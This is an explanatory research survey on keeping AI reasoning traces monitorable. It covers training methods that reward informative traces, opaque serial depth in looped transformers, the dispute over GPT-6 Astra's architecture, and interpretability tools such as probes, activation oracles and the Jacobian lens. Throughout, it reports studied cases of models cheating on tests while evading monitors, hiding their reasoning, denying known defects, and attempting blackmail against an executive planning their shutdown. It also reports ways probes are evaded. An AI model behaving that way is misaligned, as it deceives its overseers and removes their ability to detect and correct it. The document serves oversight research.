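Avoiding harmful pressure does not improve traces that are already poor. Models can also inherit bad habits when developers train them on text from older models. Reading about monitoring may be enough to make a model hide its reasoning, as one of the test models described below shows. Two studies from October 2026 therefore examine whether a developer can train monitorability directly.

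#### Rewarding traces that predict the output

Anwar and colleagues reward traces that carry more information about whatever the model does next, because ordinary training shapes a trace to help the model succeed, not to inform a monitor. Another option would be to reward a model when a monitor reads it correctly, but they note that earlier attempts at this brought limited and inconsistent gains. It would also require knowing in advance which behaviour to look for.

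Their measure is conditional mutual information. Call the prompt *X*, the trace *Z* and the output *O*. Then

I(O; Z | X) = average of [ log p(O | X, Z) − log p(O | X) ]

This is how much better someone could predict the output after reading the trace than from the prompt alone. To estimate it, the researchers have the model make *n* attempts at the same prompt. They then compute how likely each output would have been after each of the *n* traces. The reward for attempt *i* is

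rᵢ = (1 / length of oᵢ) × [ log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log( average over k of π(oᵢ | x, zₖ) ) ]

where π is the probability the model assigns. A trace earns a high reward if it makes its own output much more likely than the other traces do.

Suppose a model writes two traces for a yes-or-no question. It says yes with probability 0.9 after the first trace and 0.1 after the second, an average of 0.5. If it says yes after the first, the reward for that trace is ln(0.9 / 0.5) = 0.59. If both traces were so vague that the probability of yes was 0.5 after each, the reward would be ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0. The reward is also 0 if the model is certain to say yes after both traces, because the prompt alone settles the answer. So the method does not reward a trace for explaining something the model always does on that prompt.

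Two further features guard against side effects. The researchers cap the reward for traces that are already informative, so that training concentrates on the worst ones. They also limit how far the model may change the output it gives after a particular trace. Without this limit, a model could raise its score by inventing a private code, for instance by using one harmless phrase before every honest answer and another before every lie. The full problem is

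maximise R(θ) subject to D(π_θ ‖ π_ref) ≤ ε

Here R is the average reward with the cap. D is a chi-squared divergence that measures how much the new model's outputs differ from the old model's given the same prompt and trace. A larger ε allows more change.

Training can then improve monitorability in two ways. In what the researchers call revelation, the model behaves as before, but its trace now shows what it is doing. In replacement, the model's reasoning and behaviour both change. The objective doesn't favour either.

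#### Three damaged models

The researchers tested the method on models whose traces they had deliberately made worse.

The researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to reason briefly by penalising long responses. A judge model rated the legibility and completeness of its reasoning traces from 0 to 4, and the average on one set of science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48. Monitorability training recovered 56% of this loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered 24% of the loss and kept 73% of the reduction. These percentages call for some caution because the scores after monitorability training, listed in the paper's appendix, are slightly lower than the scores before it in the main text. The two sets presumably come from different judging runs.

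The other two tests involved misbehaviour. In one, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had learned to write programs that passed visible test cases but failed hidden ones, while evading a CoT monitor. In the other, a version of GPT-OSS-120B played a customer-support agent for a fictional company and denied product defects that it knew about. It had learned to do this from synthetic documents, and then learned from further documents that a monitor was looking for signs of concealment and that it risked being shut down. The further documents contained no examples of hidden reasoning and nobody penalised the model's reasoning traces, but it began to reason in terms of whether the company had issued a public advisory.

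| | Programming, before | Programming, after | Support, before | Support, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating or denial | 86.3% | 26.6% | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Share of it that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% | 39.5% | 93.1% |
| False alarms | 2.9% | 3.9% | 9.4% | 0.8% |
| Correct or honest answers | 11.2% | 48.6% | 17.3% | 74.6% |

Multiplying the rates of misbehavior by the monitor's miss rates gives the share of cases that a developer relying on the monitor would have missed. Undetected cheating fell from about 85% of programming attempts to about 17%, and undetected denials fell from about 34% of support conversations about real defects to about 2%. Most of the improvement in programming came from the model cheating less often, which alone would have reduced undetected cheating to about 26% of attempts. The monitor still missed nearly two-thirds of the remaining cheating.

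Without the limit on changed outputs, the programming model cheated even less, and the monitor caught 54.5% of the remaining cases. But the monitor also flagged 20.1% of honest attempts, and the model solved only 20.7% of the problems because many of its programs didn't work.

The support result is less steady than it appears in the table. Denials fell to 14.1% by step 500 of training but rose again to 24.5% by step 700, and results varied widely between runs. Detection improved more consistently. In scenarios where the model lied at least once both before and after training, the share of lies caught rose from 38.6% to 92.6%.

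Anwar and colleagues also tried the method on models they had not damaged. A monitor became better at predicting from a partial trace whether the final response would be unsafe. On one set of harmful requests, its balanced accuracy rose from 60.5% to 70.2%. The share of traces containing a passage that measurably changed the final answer rose from 41.9% to 45.5% in one test, a difference well within the statistical uncertainty.

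#### Rewarding traces that mention an influence

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) address a different problem in *Learning to Be Monitored*: a trace can predict the answer perfectly and still leave out what influenced that answer. They built pairs of prompts, one with and one without an addition that might sway the model. The addition could be relevant evidence, a suggested answer, pressure to do badly on a test or an incentive to deceive. They then used three methods to train models to describe the addition's role.

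- **Imitating a fixed set of examples.** A copy of the original model receives extra guidance to explain how it used or rejected the addition. A second copy learns to produce the screened responses without that guidance.
- **Reinforcement learning.** One judge decides whether the answer matches what the addition was pushing for, and another decides whether the trace cites the addition and commits to that answer. The model earns +4 if both say yes, −2 if only one does, and 0 if neither does.
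- **Learning from its own attempts.** The model writes its own responses, and a frozen copy with the extra guidance indicates, token by token, what it would have written. Only the trace's tokens count in training, not the answer's.

The researchers tested three open-weight models, Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Mistral Small 3.2-24B, each with three monitors. They scored the results with a variant of g-mean² on a scale from 0 to 100. Scores improved for all 27 combinations of model, method and monitor. Gains ranged from 0.01 to 5.83 points for Qwen3.5-9B and from 2.81 to 30.52 for Mistral, which started with the lowest scores. Reinforcement learning produced the largest gain, raising Mistral's score from 45.76 to 76.28 with one of the monitors. The methods had different training budgets, so the results don't show which is best.

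Fu and colleagues also show that the usual score can overstate a monitor's performance, because it assumes that as many of the flagged answers as possible were caused by the hint. In the earlier example of a hint that raised the rate of one answer from 25% to 85%, the hint accounted for about 60 of every 85 such answers. If a monitor flags 51 of the 85, it may have found 51 of the 60, or 85%. But if 25 of the flagged answers weren't caused by the hint, it found only 26 of the 60, or 43%. Scored on this lower bound, 26 of the 27 combinations still improved, though some gains shrank. On one task, the usual score rose by 12.45 points while the lower bound fell by 6.22.

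### Whether the training repairs the reasoning or its appearance

Better scores could mean that the trace is more closely tied to what the model does, or that the model has learned what a monitorable trace looks like. The two studies offer different amounts of evidence on this.

Anwar and colleagues gave the repaired programming model's traces to the original, cheating model and had it write the code that followed. It solved 47.6% of the problems, compared with 12.0% after its own traces. The repaired model solved 48.2% after the same repaired traces. The traces had a large effect on the code, and the effect was much the same for both models, which is evidence against the traces containing hidden meaning that only the repaired model could use.

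But this doesn't show that the traces give the model's reasons. The objective rewards a trace for predicting the output, and the easiest way to do that is to state the output in advance. Several of the repaired support traces end with "Final answer: yes". A monitor can use that line to predict whether the model will deny a defect, but a researcher learns little from it about why the model would. The objective also doesn't require a trace to mention influences like the patient's sex in Bürger and colleagues' experiment, since the trace could predict the diagnosis without doing so.

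Fu and colleagues' reinforcement learning rewards a model for mentioning influences but doesn't check whether they were real. If a hint points to D, a model that would have chosen D anyway still earns the full +4 for choosing it and crediting the hint. On the deception and sandbagging tasks, a model earns the most by deceiving or failing on purpose and explaining that the prompt told it to, while one that stays honest earns nothing. This may make models more candid about misbehaviour but also more likely to misbehave.

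One of their examples shows how hard it is to judge such traces. Qwen3.5-9B was asked to write the main selling point for an app that supposedly protects privacy but collects user data, and was told that leaving out privacy would lead to fewer downloads and a missed promotion. Before training, the model wrote that it must refuse to deceive for the sake of downloads, then advertised privacy anyway. After each kind of training, it still advertised privacy but cited the pressure in the prompt. Its trace then matched its answer, and all three monitors marked it as clear. It is unknown whether the pressure caused the answer, because the model had given essentially the same answer before training while claiming to reject the pressure. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish better faithfulness.

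Researchers could test whether a model credits hints that did not affect its answer. They could collect questions that the model nearly always answers the same way without a hint, then add a hint that points to that answer. If training has made the trace reflect what produced the answer, the trace should describe the hint as agreeing with a conclusion the model reached independently. If the model has only learned to mention hints, it will credit these hints about as often as hints that change its answer.

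The more important test gives the model a reason to hide something. Researchers would start with a model that has a known bad habit detectable from its actions, such as planting a particular flaw in code. They would apply monitorability training on unrelated tasks, so that the training never rewards the model for admitting the habit, and then measure how often a monitor that reads only the trace catches it. They would then tell the model that a monitor is reading its trace, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, and in a separate condition instruct it to avoid detection.

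Suppose the monitor catches 40% of cases before the training and 90% after it. If it still catches close to 90% when the model knows about the monitor, the training has probably made the reasoning harder to separate from the act. If the figure drops back to 40%, the model can control whether it reasons openly, and the training has mainly improved traces in cases where the model had nothing to gain by hiding. The test only works if the behavior being monitored survives the training, so researchers should run the same scenarios before and after and count how many cases remain.

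Neither Fu and colleagues nor Anwar and colleagues ran this test. The former did not test concealment, and the latter measured a related property, controllability, which is how often a model follows instructions about its trace. After adjusting for length, the undamaged model followed such instructions 3.2% of the time, the shortened model 6.1%, and the repaired versions 6.0% and 7.0%. The repair therefore added little control over the trace, but it didn't remove the control gained from the shortening.

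Both methods put optimisation pressure on the trace, which OpenAI advises against. Baker and colleagues' experiment rewarded the model for not mentioning its cheating, whereas these methods reward it for writing more informatively. Anwar and colleagues also leave monitors out of the reward, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade. These differences make concealment less likely, but the model has still learned to write the trace for a score, which makes the trace weaker evidence about the model's motives.

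Until someone runs the concealment test on a capable model, developers have good reason to keep traces out of the reward in their main training and to try monitorability training on copies. The best candidates are models with known damage, such as those whose traces became very short under earlier length penalties. Developers should also keep the pre-repair version. If the repaired model later writes that it has no hidden aims, researchers will need the earlier traces to judge whether the model has changed or only what it writes has.

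## Architecture choices and reasoning that is never written down

Training influences what a model writes in its trace, but how much it has to write depends partly on its architecture, which limits how many calculations it can do in sequence before producing the next token.

A large model does an enormous number of calculations for each token, but most of them run in parallel. A long deduction also needs sequential steps, each using the results of earlier ones. In a standard transformer, the number of layers limits how many of these steps the model can do between tokens.

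### Counting the steps between tokens

The number of layers is a rough measure of this chain, because a layer in one design may do more than a layer in another. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind proposed a more precise measure, opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of computation with no readable intermediate result. They describe a network as a circuit of simple operations, each on at most two numbers, and count the operations along the longest path. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because the circuit can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results. Adding 1,024 numbers takes ten. A layer consists mostly of large sums, so it counts as dozens of steps.

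Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of at most 4,490 for Google's Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters and at most 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. The larger model has 27 times the parameters but only about 2.6 times the depth, so developers have been able to make standard transformers much bigger without greatly lengthening the unwritten part of their reasoning.

The result depends on what counts as readable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a rule for deciding. A point in the network counts as readable if the model learned to produce human-understandable material there during pretraining, such as text or code. The developer must not have added outputs that lack such a meaning, or changed the model so that it treats the tokens as a different kind of data. By this rule, the depth of a standard transformer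 is roughly

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

where *L* is the number of layers, *d* is how many numbers represent each token, and *S* is the length of the text in tokens.

A developer can calculate this depth before training begins, unlike monitorability scores. But depth reflects almost nothing that happens in training. It stays the same if RL turns a model's trace into gibberish, or if training teaches the model to do several steps of a written solution in a single pass. Depth is therefore an estimate of how much reasoning could stay unwritten, and a developer still needs monitorability tests to find out how much the model actually leaves out of its trace.

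### Four designs compared

The following example is hypothetical because leading developers don't publish their layer counts. It adapts an illustration from the blog Astral Codex Ten, in which a harmful plan takes 1,000 layers' worth of processing.

A standard transformer with 120 layers needs nine passes for this plan, since 1,000 / 120 is about 8.3, so it has to write out an intermediate result eight times. With 180 layers, it would need six passes and five written results.

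A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, gains depth by running some of its layers more than once instead of adding layers. If 60 of its 120 layers run twice, information passes through 60 + 2 × 60 = 180 layers before the model produces the next token. Astral Codex Ten concludes that this much looping is no worse for safety than building a 180-layer model, which developers could always do.

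In the fourth design, the top layer's output vector goes straight to the bottom layer as the next input. This loop can repeat indefinitely, and the model writes no tokens until it begins its answer.

| Design | Separate layers | Layers passed between tokens | Passes for the plan | Intermediate results in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 120 | 120 | 9 | 8 |
| Deeper transformer | 180 | 180 | 6 | 5 |
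| Looped transformer | 120 | 180 | 6 | 5 |
| Vectors fed back | 120 | no fixed limit | 9 | 0 |

Going from eight written intermediate results to five can nearly triple the chance that a monitor misses a model's plan. If each result has an independent 30% chance of revealing the plan, the monitor would miss it about 6% of the time with eight results (0.7⁸) and 17% of the time with five (0.7⁵). Real intermediate results are not independent, however, and a model might make all of them look innocent.

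By Sheffield and colleagues' formula, the fourth design can be much deeper than the others. With 16,384 numbers per token and a text of 131,072 tokens, each layer counts as 90 steps. The standard model then has a depth of 10,800 steps, and the deeper and looped models have 16,200. A model of the fourth design that fed vectors back 1,000 times would have a depth of 10.8 million. Among open-weight models that reason in text, Sheffield and colleagues found none above 17,000.

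Vectors fed back into the model also carry far more information than tokens do. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 131,072 conveys 17 bits, while a vector of 16,384 numbers at 16 bits each can hold about 262,000 bits. In a standard transformer, the top layers' results have to pass through tokens before the bottom layers can use them. This is one reason real traces run to thousands of tokens.

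### From research designs to released models

Coconut, which Meta researchers described in 2024, uses the fourth design. It feeds the vector from the model's final layer back in as the next input, without first turning it into a token. In 2025, Geiping and others trained a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters that repeats only its middle layers. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026), a 2025 Google paper found that a model with *k* layers run *L* times performed close to one with *k* × *L* separate layers on many reasoning tasks.

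Looping has since reached small models that people can use for ordinary reasoning tasks. Ouro, from ByteDance, runs its whole stack four times by default, so the larger version's 48 layers act like 192. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs 22 layers twice. Researchers have also kept developing the more radical designs. A "full-bandwidth transformer", described in August 2026, passes vectors forward alongside its written tokens. Its written trace could look normal while the vectors carry a much longer chain of reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues count this design as high depth because at least one long path avoids the text.

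Astral Codex Ten gives two reasons why developers have not looped their models without limit. Each loop uses computing power, so with a fixed amount of it, more loops per token mean fewer tokens. Repeating a layer also applies the same knowledge again, whereas a new layer can store more. Removing the written trace altogether faces a different, practical obstacle, which research could remove. Nobody yet knows how to train a model to reason well in vectors, because pretraining provides countless examples of people reasoning in words but none of reasoning in vectors.

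### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

At the start of September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth and that this raised security concerns. According to *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026), several OpenAI researchers accused The Information of causing undue alarm and said the company had limited its use of recurrent depth to keep the model's reasoning legible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, promised to share more about the architecture later.

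Pachocki wrote that the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He still expected monitoring to become harder, "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) points out that he had co-authored the 2025 position paper that asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability.

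#### Whether Astra is looped

The evidence that Astra uses some looping is fairly strong. OpenAI's researchers defended how much looping they had used, which would make little sense if they had used none. Kahn and Understanding AI both treat its use as established. But OpenAI has not said how many layers repeat or how often.

That leaves open how much of Astra's reasoning goes unwritten because of the loops. Every transformer does some unwritten reasoning between tokens, and Astra still writes traces on hard problems. The increase in depth from the reported design could be anywhere from modest to large, and Pachocki's figure is the only public information that narrows the range.

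#### Whether the depth is modest

Outsiders can't check that figure because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth and Pachocki did not explain how he counted. If his figure is right, it rules out anything like unlimited feedback of vectors, which would make Astra hundreds or thousands of times deeper than GPT-4.

But GPT-4 came out in 2023, so for monitoring it is more useful to compare Astra with the models just before it. Sheffield and colleagues think those models may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep. For example, if GPT-4 had 120 layers and GPT-5.6 Sol had 80, an Astra with an effective depth of 240 would fit Pachocki's statement and still be three times as deep as Sol. Sheffield and colleagues also found that open-weight models have barely grown deeper in recent years, so even a doubling would equal years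 of ordinary growth.

Pachocki's statement also leaves unclear whether his figure counts the path through a single pass or through the whole response. The difference matters if loops share stored computations. Transformers store some of what they compute for each token and reuse it when processing later tokens. MBaert, in a forum post that Sheffield and colleagues cite, warns that sharing this store between loops may undermine the usual limit on depth. If the first loop on a new token can use what the last loop computed for the previous one, a chain of reasoning can continue from token to token without going through the text, and its depth would grow with the length of the trace.

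#### Whether monitoring would get harder anyway

The claim that other causes contribute is well supported. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, examines whether looping explains Astra's shorter traces. According to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, a Chinese translation of the article, he thinks it more likely that a better model makes fewer mistakes and so needs fewer tokens to correct them. He notes that in the GPT-5.6 family, Luna uses 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, yet nobody calls Sol less interpretable for that reason. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that Korbak, while he was still at OpenAI, also attributed the decline to greater capability.

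Raschka's comparison explains why traces are shorter better than it explains why they are less informative. Astra's traces sometimes omitted an influence on its answer even when they were as long as Sol's. The effects of capability and architecture are also hard to separate, because extra depth may help a model solve a problem without writing out its reasoning. According to Инк, OpenAI's November 2026 study identifies architecture as one cause of the lost transparency. That doesn't contradict Pachocki's forecast, since monitoring could get harder for other reasons and looping could still add to the difficulty.

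The most direct evidence about looping comes from much smaller models. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, ran Ouro with four, six and eight loops. On five of their eight tasks, the prompt included the correct answer as the user's guess, and a monitor checked whether the model acknowledged in its trace that it had relied on this guess. In some runs, the prompt also told the model to hide that it had done so.

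With that instruction, the smaller Ouro model became harder to monitor as the number of loops rose from four to eight. Its score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic puzzles, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science questions and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering questions. In one puzzle about matching students to chapter titles, the trace referred to the user's guess 22 times with four loops, six times with six and not at all with eight. The final answer stayed the same apart from one misspelt title. Scores on the other five tasks changed little. Across all the comparisons, neither trace length nor answer accuracy explained the changes.

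Ouro normally uses four loops, so eight is outside its usual setting. The decline also appeared when the prompt asked for concealment, so the extra loops may mainly have made the model better at following that instruction. This would resemble the rise in controllability that OpenAI measured in Astra.

Wang and colleagues also compared Nanbeige4.2-3B with six models that don't loop. When the models weren't instructed to hide anything, Nanbeige4.2-3B scored 81.35% on average, and the others scored between 67.18% and 76.92%. The models differ in their training data and methods, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of looping, but it counts against the idea that a looped model must be hard to monitor. Kuhn and others, whom Wang and colleagues cite, found deeply recurrent models less robustly monitorable than ordinary ones in one setting. The evidence so far suggests that more loops can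 make traces less informative on some tasks when the model has a reason to hide something, but it is too limited to show how much looping contributed to Astra's decline.

#### Whether the precedent matters more

Several of the experts Kahn spoke to were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent. They feared that OpenAI had made looping normal and that other companies would adopt it and go further, until nobody could read how their models reason. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be "violating one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". According to Understanding AI, the three researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed argued more broadly in their joint letter that companies relying on monitorability for safety should not go ahead with any development that reduces it further.

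Looping does make it easier to increase depth further. In the hypothetical model, running the same 60 layers three times raises the depth from 180 to 240, and running them eight times raises it to 540, enough to complete the 1,000-step plan in two passes. The developer adds no new layers, and in some designs it can change the number of loops after training. Building a standard transformer with 540 layers would be a far larger undertaking. Each increase would also look small compared with the previous depth, so a company could reach a depth it would once have rejected without making an obviously radical decision.

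However, OpenAI didn't introduce looping. ByteDance and others had released looped models before Astra, so the technique would probably have spread anyway. The drawbacks that Astral Codex Ten describes may also keep the number of loops low. A red line at looping would also be misplaced, because it would forbid a 60-layer model that loops twice while allowing a 120-layer model of the same depth.

Pachocki shares some of the critics' concern. According to 华尔街见闻, he wanted to prevent a race towards unmonitorable models but thought confused reporting might start one. If rivals believe that OpenAI has abandoned readable reasoning, they have less reason to preserve their own. That makes OpenAI's silence about the architecture harder to justify, because publishing the model's depth would correct exaggerated reports and show whether later models go further. The critics have the stronger case on precedent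 as long as no company has committed to a maximum depth. Proposals for such limits depend on a measure of depth that outsiders can compare between models.

### Research that would inform the choice

#### Matched models

Researchers could separate the effect of looping on monitorability from the effect of depth by training three models on the same data with the same methods. The first might have 24 layers, the second 24 layers of which 12 run twice, and the third 36 separate layers. The second and third have the same depth, so a difference in monitorability between them would come from repeating layers. A difference between the first and third would come from depth or from the greater ability that depth brings.

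The researchers could separate the effects of depth and ability by saving snapshots of both models throughout training and comparing those with equal scores on ordinary tasks. If the deeper model's traces are still less informative, capability alone can't explain the difference. The comparison should include prompts that give the models a reason to hide something, because Wang and colleagues found the largest effects with such prompts.

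Academic groups can do this with small models, but only a large developer can find out whether the results hold at Astra's scale. If Astra still works with fewer loops, OpenAI may be able to do this with less compute by running the same model at several depths.

#### A published depth figure

A company can report its model's depth without revealing the model's design. Sheffield and colleagues suggest publishing a ratio to a model whose architecture is public, such as "1.5 times the depth of Gemma 3 27B". Both depths have to be calculated with the same method. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' automatic calculator, for instance, gives results about 28% higher than their hand calculations. If a model can vary how many times it loops, the company should report the greatest depth it uses in practice.

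Some figures will still need explanation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high depth for its number of layers, which Sheffield and colleagues attribute to a flaw in their definition. The model performs a long series of operations that each take very little compute. Kimi K3 also has a high figure, but they consider its design a real, though moderate, concern. They would also like companies to disclose when they train a model on text from a deeper one, because the shallower model might learn skills it could not have developed alone, such as hiding messages in ordinary-looking reasoning.

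#### Decoding looped states

Depth matters less if people can read what passes through the loop. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts many tokens at once and revises them in repeated steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at 608,016 if its intermediate states are unreadable, which is 28.6 times that of the comparable Gemma 4 model. If they are readable, the figure drops to 23,571, or 1.1 times that of the Gemma 4 model.

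To test a looped model, researchers could start with questions that have a known intermediate answer, such as "Where was the person who wrote this novel born?" The model has to identify the author first. If a decoding tool can recover the author's name from the vectors after the first loop, that is promising, but the model might not be using it. So the researchers would replace those vectors with ones from a question about another author. If the answer changes to the second author's birthplace, the vectors carried the intermediate result.

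As a harder test of anything said to be readable, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend searching for questions that an observer can't answer from the intermediate states, even though the states must contain the answer. For a looped model, one such question is whether it is pursuing a secret task that the researchers gave it. A tool that reliably recovers authors' names might still fail to detect the secret task.

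## Interpretability as a replacement for reading the trace

Tools that decode a looped model's vectors would be useful for ordinary models too, since every model does some reasoning between tokens. To replace trace reading, such a tool would have to detect intentions that the model doesn't write down. Covert sandbagging by GPT-6 Astra is a good example, because neither the model's trace nor its actions reliably reveal it. The tool would also have to work on agentic tasks that run to millions of tokens, cost little enough to run continuously, and have known error rates.

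Detectors need especially low error rates on long tasks. If a detector checks every token and raises a false alarm on one harmless token in a million, about 63% of harmless million-token transcripts would set off at least one alarm, assuming the errors are independent. Real errors cluster, so the true share would be lower, but a detector that looks nearly perfect on short prompts may still be unusable on long tasks.

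The main candidates are linear probes, models that answer questions about another model's activations, and a recent technique called the Jacobian lens.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier. It takes the list of numbers *h* that a model computes for one token at one layer, and calculates

p = σ(w · h + b)

*w* holds one weight for each number in *h*, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers fit *w* and *b* to labelled examples so that *p* is high when the property they want to detect is present. If *h* has 10,000 numbers, the probe needs about 20,000 arithmetic operations per token. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs about 200 billion operations, so the probe adds roughly a ten-millionth to the computation.

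In an early test, Anthropic used a model trained to write insecure code when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024 and normal code when it indicated 2023. The researchers recorded the model's activations on the question "Are you doing something dangerous?", answered once with "yes" and once with "no", and built a probe from the difference. The probe almost perfectly separated the prompts that would trigger insecure code from those that wouldn't, although it was built without any examples of insecure code. A planted defect may be easier to find than one that a model develops in ordinary training.

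Probes have since become part of the safeguards on commercial models. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both described systems in which probes screen all traffic and a language model examines what they flag. Anthropic's system checks both requests and answers to detect help with chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. Google DeepMind's checks only requests, to detect people seeking help with cyberattacks. In that setting, existing jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method tested. Both systems look for misuse by people, which is easier to label than a model's own intentions because the dangerous content is in the conversation.

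Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) comes closer to what a replacement would need. Goodfire, which sells interpretability software, reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that probes can detect it in real time.

A probe finds only the property that researchers trained it to find, and a model can be trained to evade the probe. Henry cites work in which Bailey and others reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, though they needed access to the probe or control over the model's training. Penalising a model for setting off a probe could therefore cause the same problem as penalising its trace.

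### Models that answer questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made each oracle by fine-tuning a copy of the model they wanted to study. The oracle's prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation vector *v* from the other model to the oracle's own vector *h*:

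h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

This scales *v* to the length of *h*, so the oracle can read activations of different sizes without separate adjustment.

Each oracle was trained on about a million examples. Some were questions about instructions the model had received, such as what tone to take, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the place the activations came from, which requires no human labelling. Training took 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 GPU-hours, on a newer type of chip, for a 70-billion-parameter model.

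The researchers then tested the oracles on models that kept secrets. In one test, 20 models had each learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without stating it. The oracle received activations from conversations in which the word did not appear. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, models followed encoded instructions that they had learned not to reveal, and the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52%. On three of four tasks, the best oracles matched or beat every other method, including those that only prompt the model.

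Those results are impressive for a tool that nobody had trained on models with secrets, but a 21% success rate means most of the oracle's answers were wrong. The errors are also hard to spot because the oracle's answers are fluent whether they are right or wrong. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites an earlier finding that about half of oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check. One partial remedy is to ask the same question several times and keep an answer only if the oracle gives it most of the time.

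A correct answer can also be less useful than it looks, because the oracle may reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and answer from that (*Building Better Activation Oracles*, 2026). A monitor could have read that text directly. The secret-word test is less vulnerable to this problem because the word isn't in the text. Another reason a negative answer is weak evidence is that the oracle may be unable to put into words a concept that is present in the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines such blind spots in fine-tuned oracles.

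Oracles are better suited to investigating suspicious episodes than to monitoring everything. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses a 27-billion-parameter oracle that reads activations from up to 2,048 tokens of a transcript at a time. Covering a million-token transcript would take at least 489 questions to the oracle.

### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic researchers introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It shows which words an activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later, even if the model never writes them. For each layer ℓ, Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a small change in the activation at one token *t* affects the final layer at that token and every later one, *t′*. They averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

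J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The method reads an activation by multiplying it by J_ℓ and applying the model's usual output step, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens form a list of words. The method needs no labelled examples, and reading a layer takes little more than one matrix multiplication.

About 25 of these word-directions are typically active at once in the middle layers. Together they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations, but the model seems to depend on them for multi-step reasoning. The researchers compare them to the "global workspace" in a neuroscience theory, a small store of information that many brain processes can use.

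They tested whether the words affect the model's answers. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

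In a test closer to what overseers need, Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and discovered that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "threat", along with "fake" and "fictional". After the researchers removed the directions for words associated with tests, the model wrote that it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0 of 180. In most runs it still refused on ethical grounds.

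Another result suggests that the lens could help when traces become less informative. Blocking the most active word-directions hurt the model's performance on mathematics problems much less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly. The researchers infer that, when it can write, the model puts down in text what it would otherwise have to hold internally. If so, the lens should reveal more of this sort of reasoning when a model stops writing it out.

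The model also had trouble keeping concepts out of the lens. When the researchers told it not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while it copied an unrelated sentence, related words still appeared. The same happened in nearly every trial with 40 concepts. Some other instructions worked better, and a model that can control its trace as well as Astra can might also have more control over its activations.

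However, the lens lists words without showing how they are related. "Blackmail" might appear because a model is planning it, has noticed someone else doing it or is about to refuse to do it. Ideas that take more than one token to express appear in pieces, and some lists make no sense to a reader. Gurnee and colleagues also found that routine processing can bypass the word-directions, and warn that a well-practised misaligned behaviour might do the same.

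### Why researchers need readable traces to test these tools

To measure how often a tool misses an intention, researchers need cases where they already know the intention. Actions seldom reveal it, but readable traces can provide thousands of labelled examples of motives that models developed in ordinary training. For instance, if OpenAI made the research model from the Hugging Face incident available, researchers could check whether a probe can tell the agents that were mainly interested in the scorer from those that mainly wanted solutions.

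Once traces stop being informative, researchers will have to rely mainly on behaviours they have planted themselves, because they will no longer be able to collect labels for natural behaviour.

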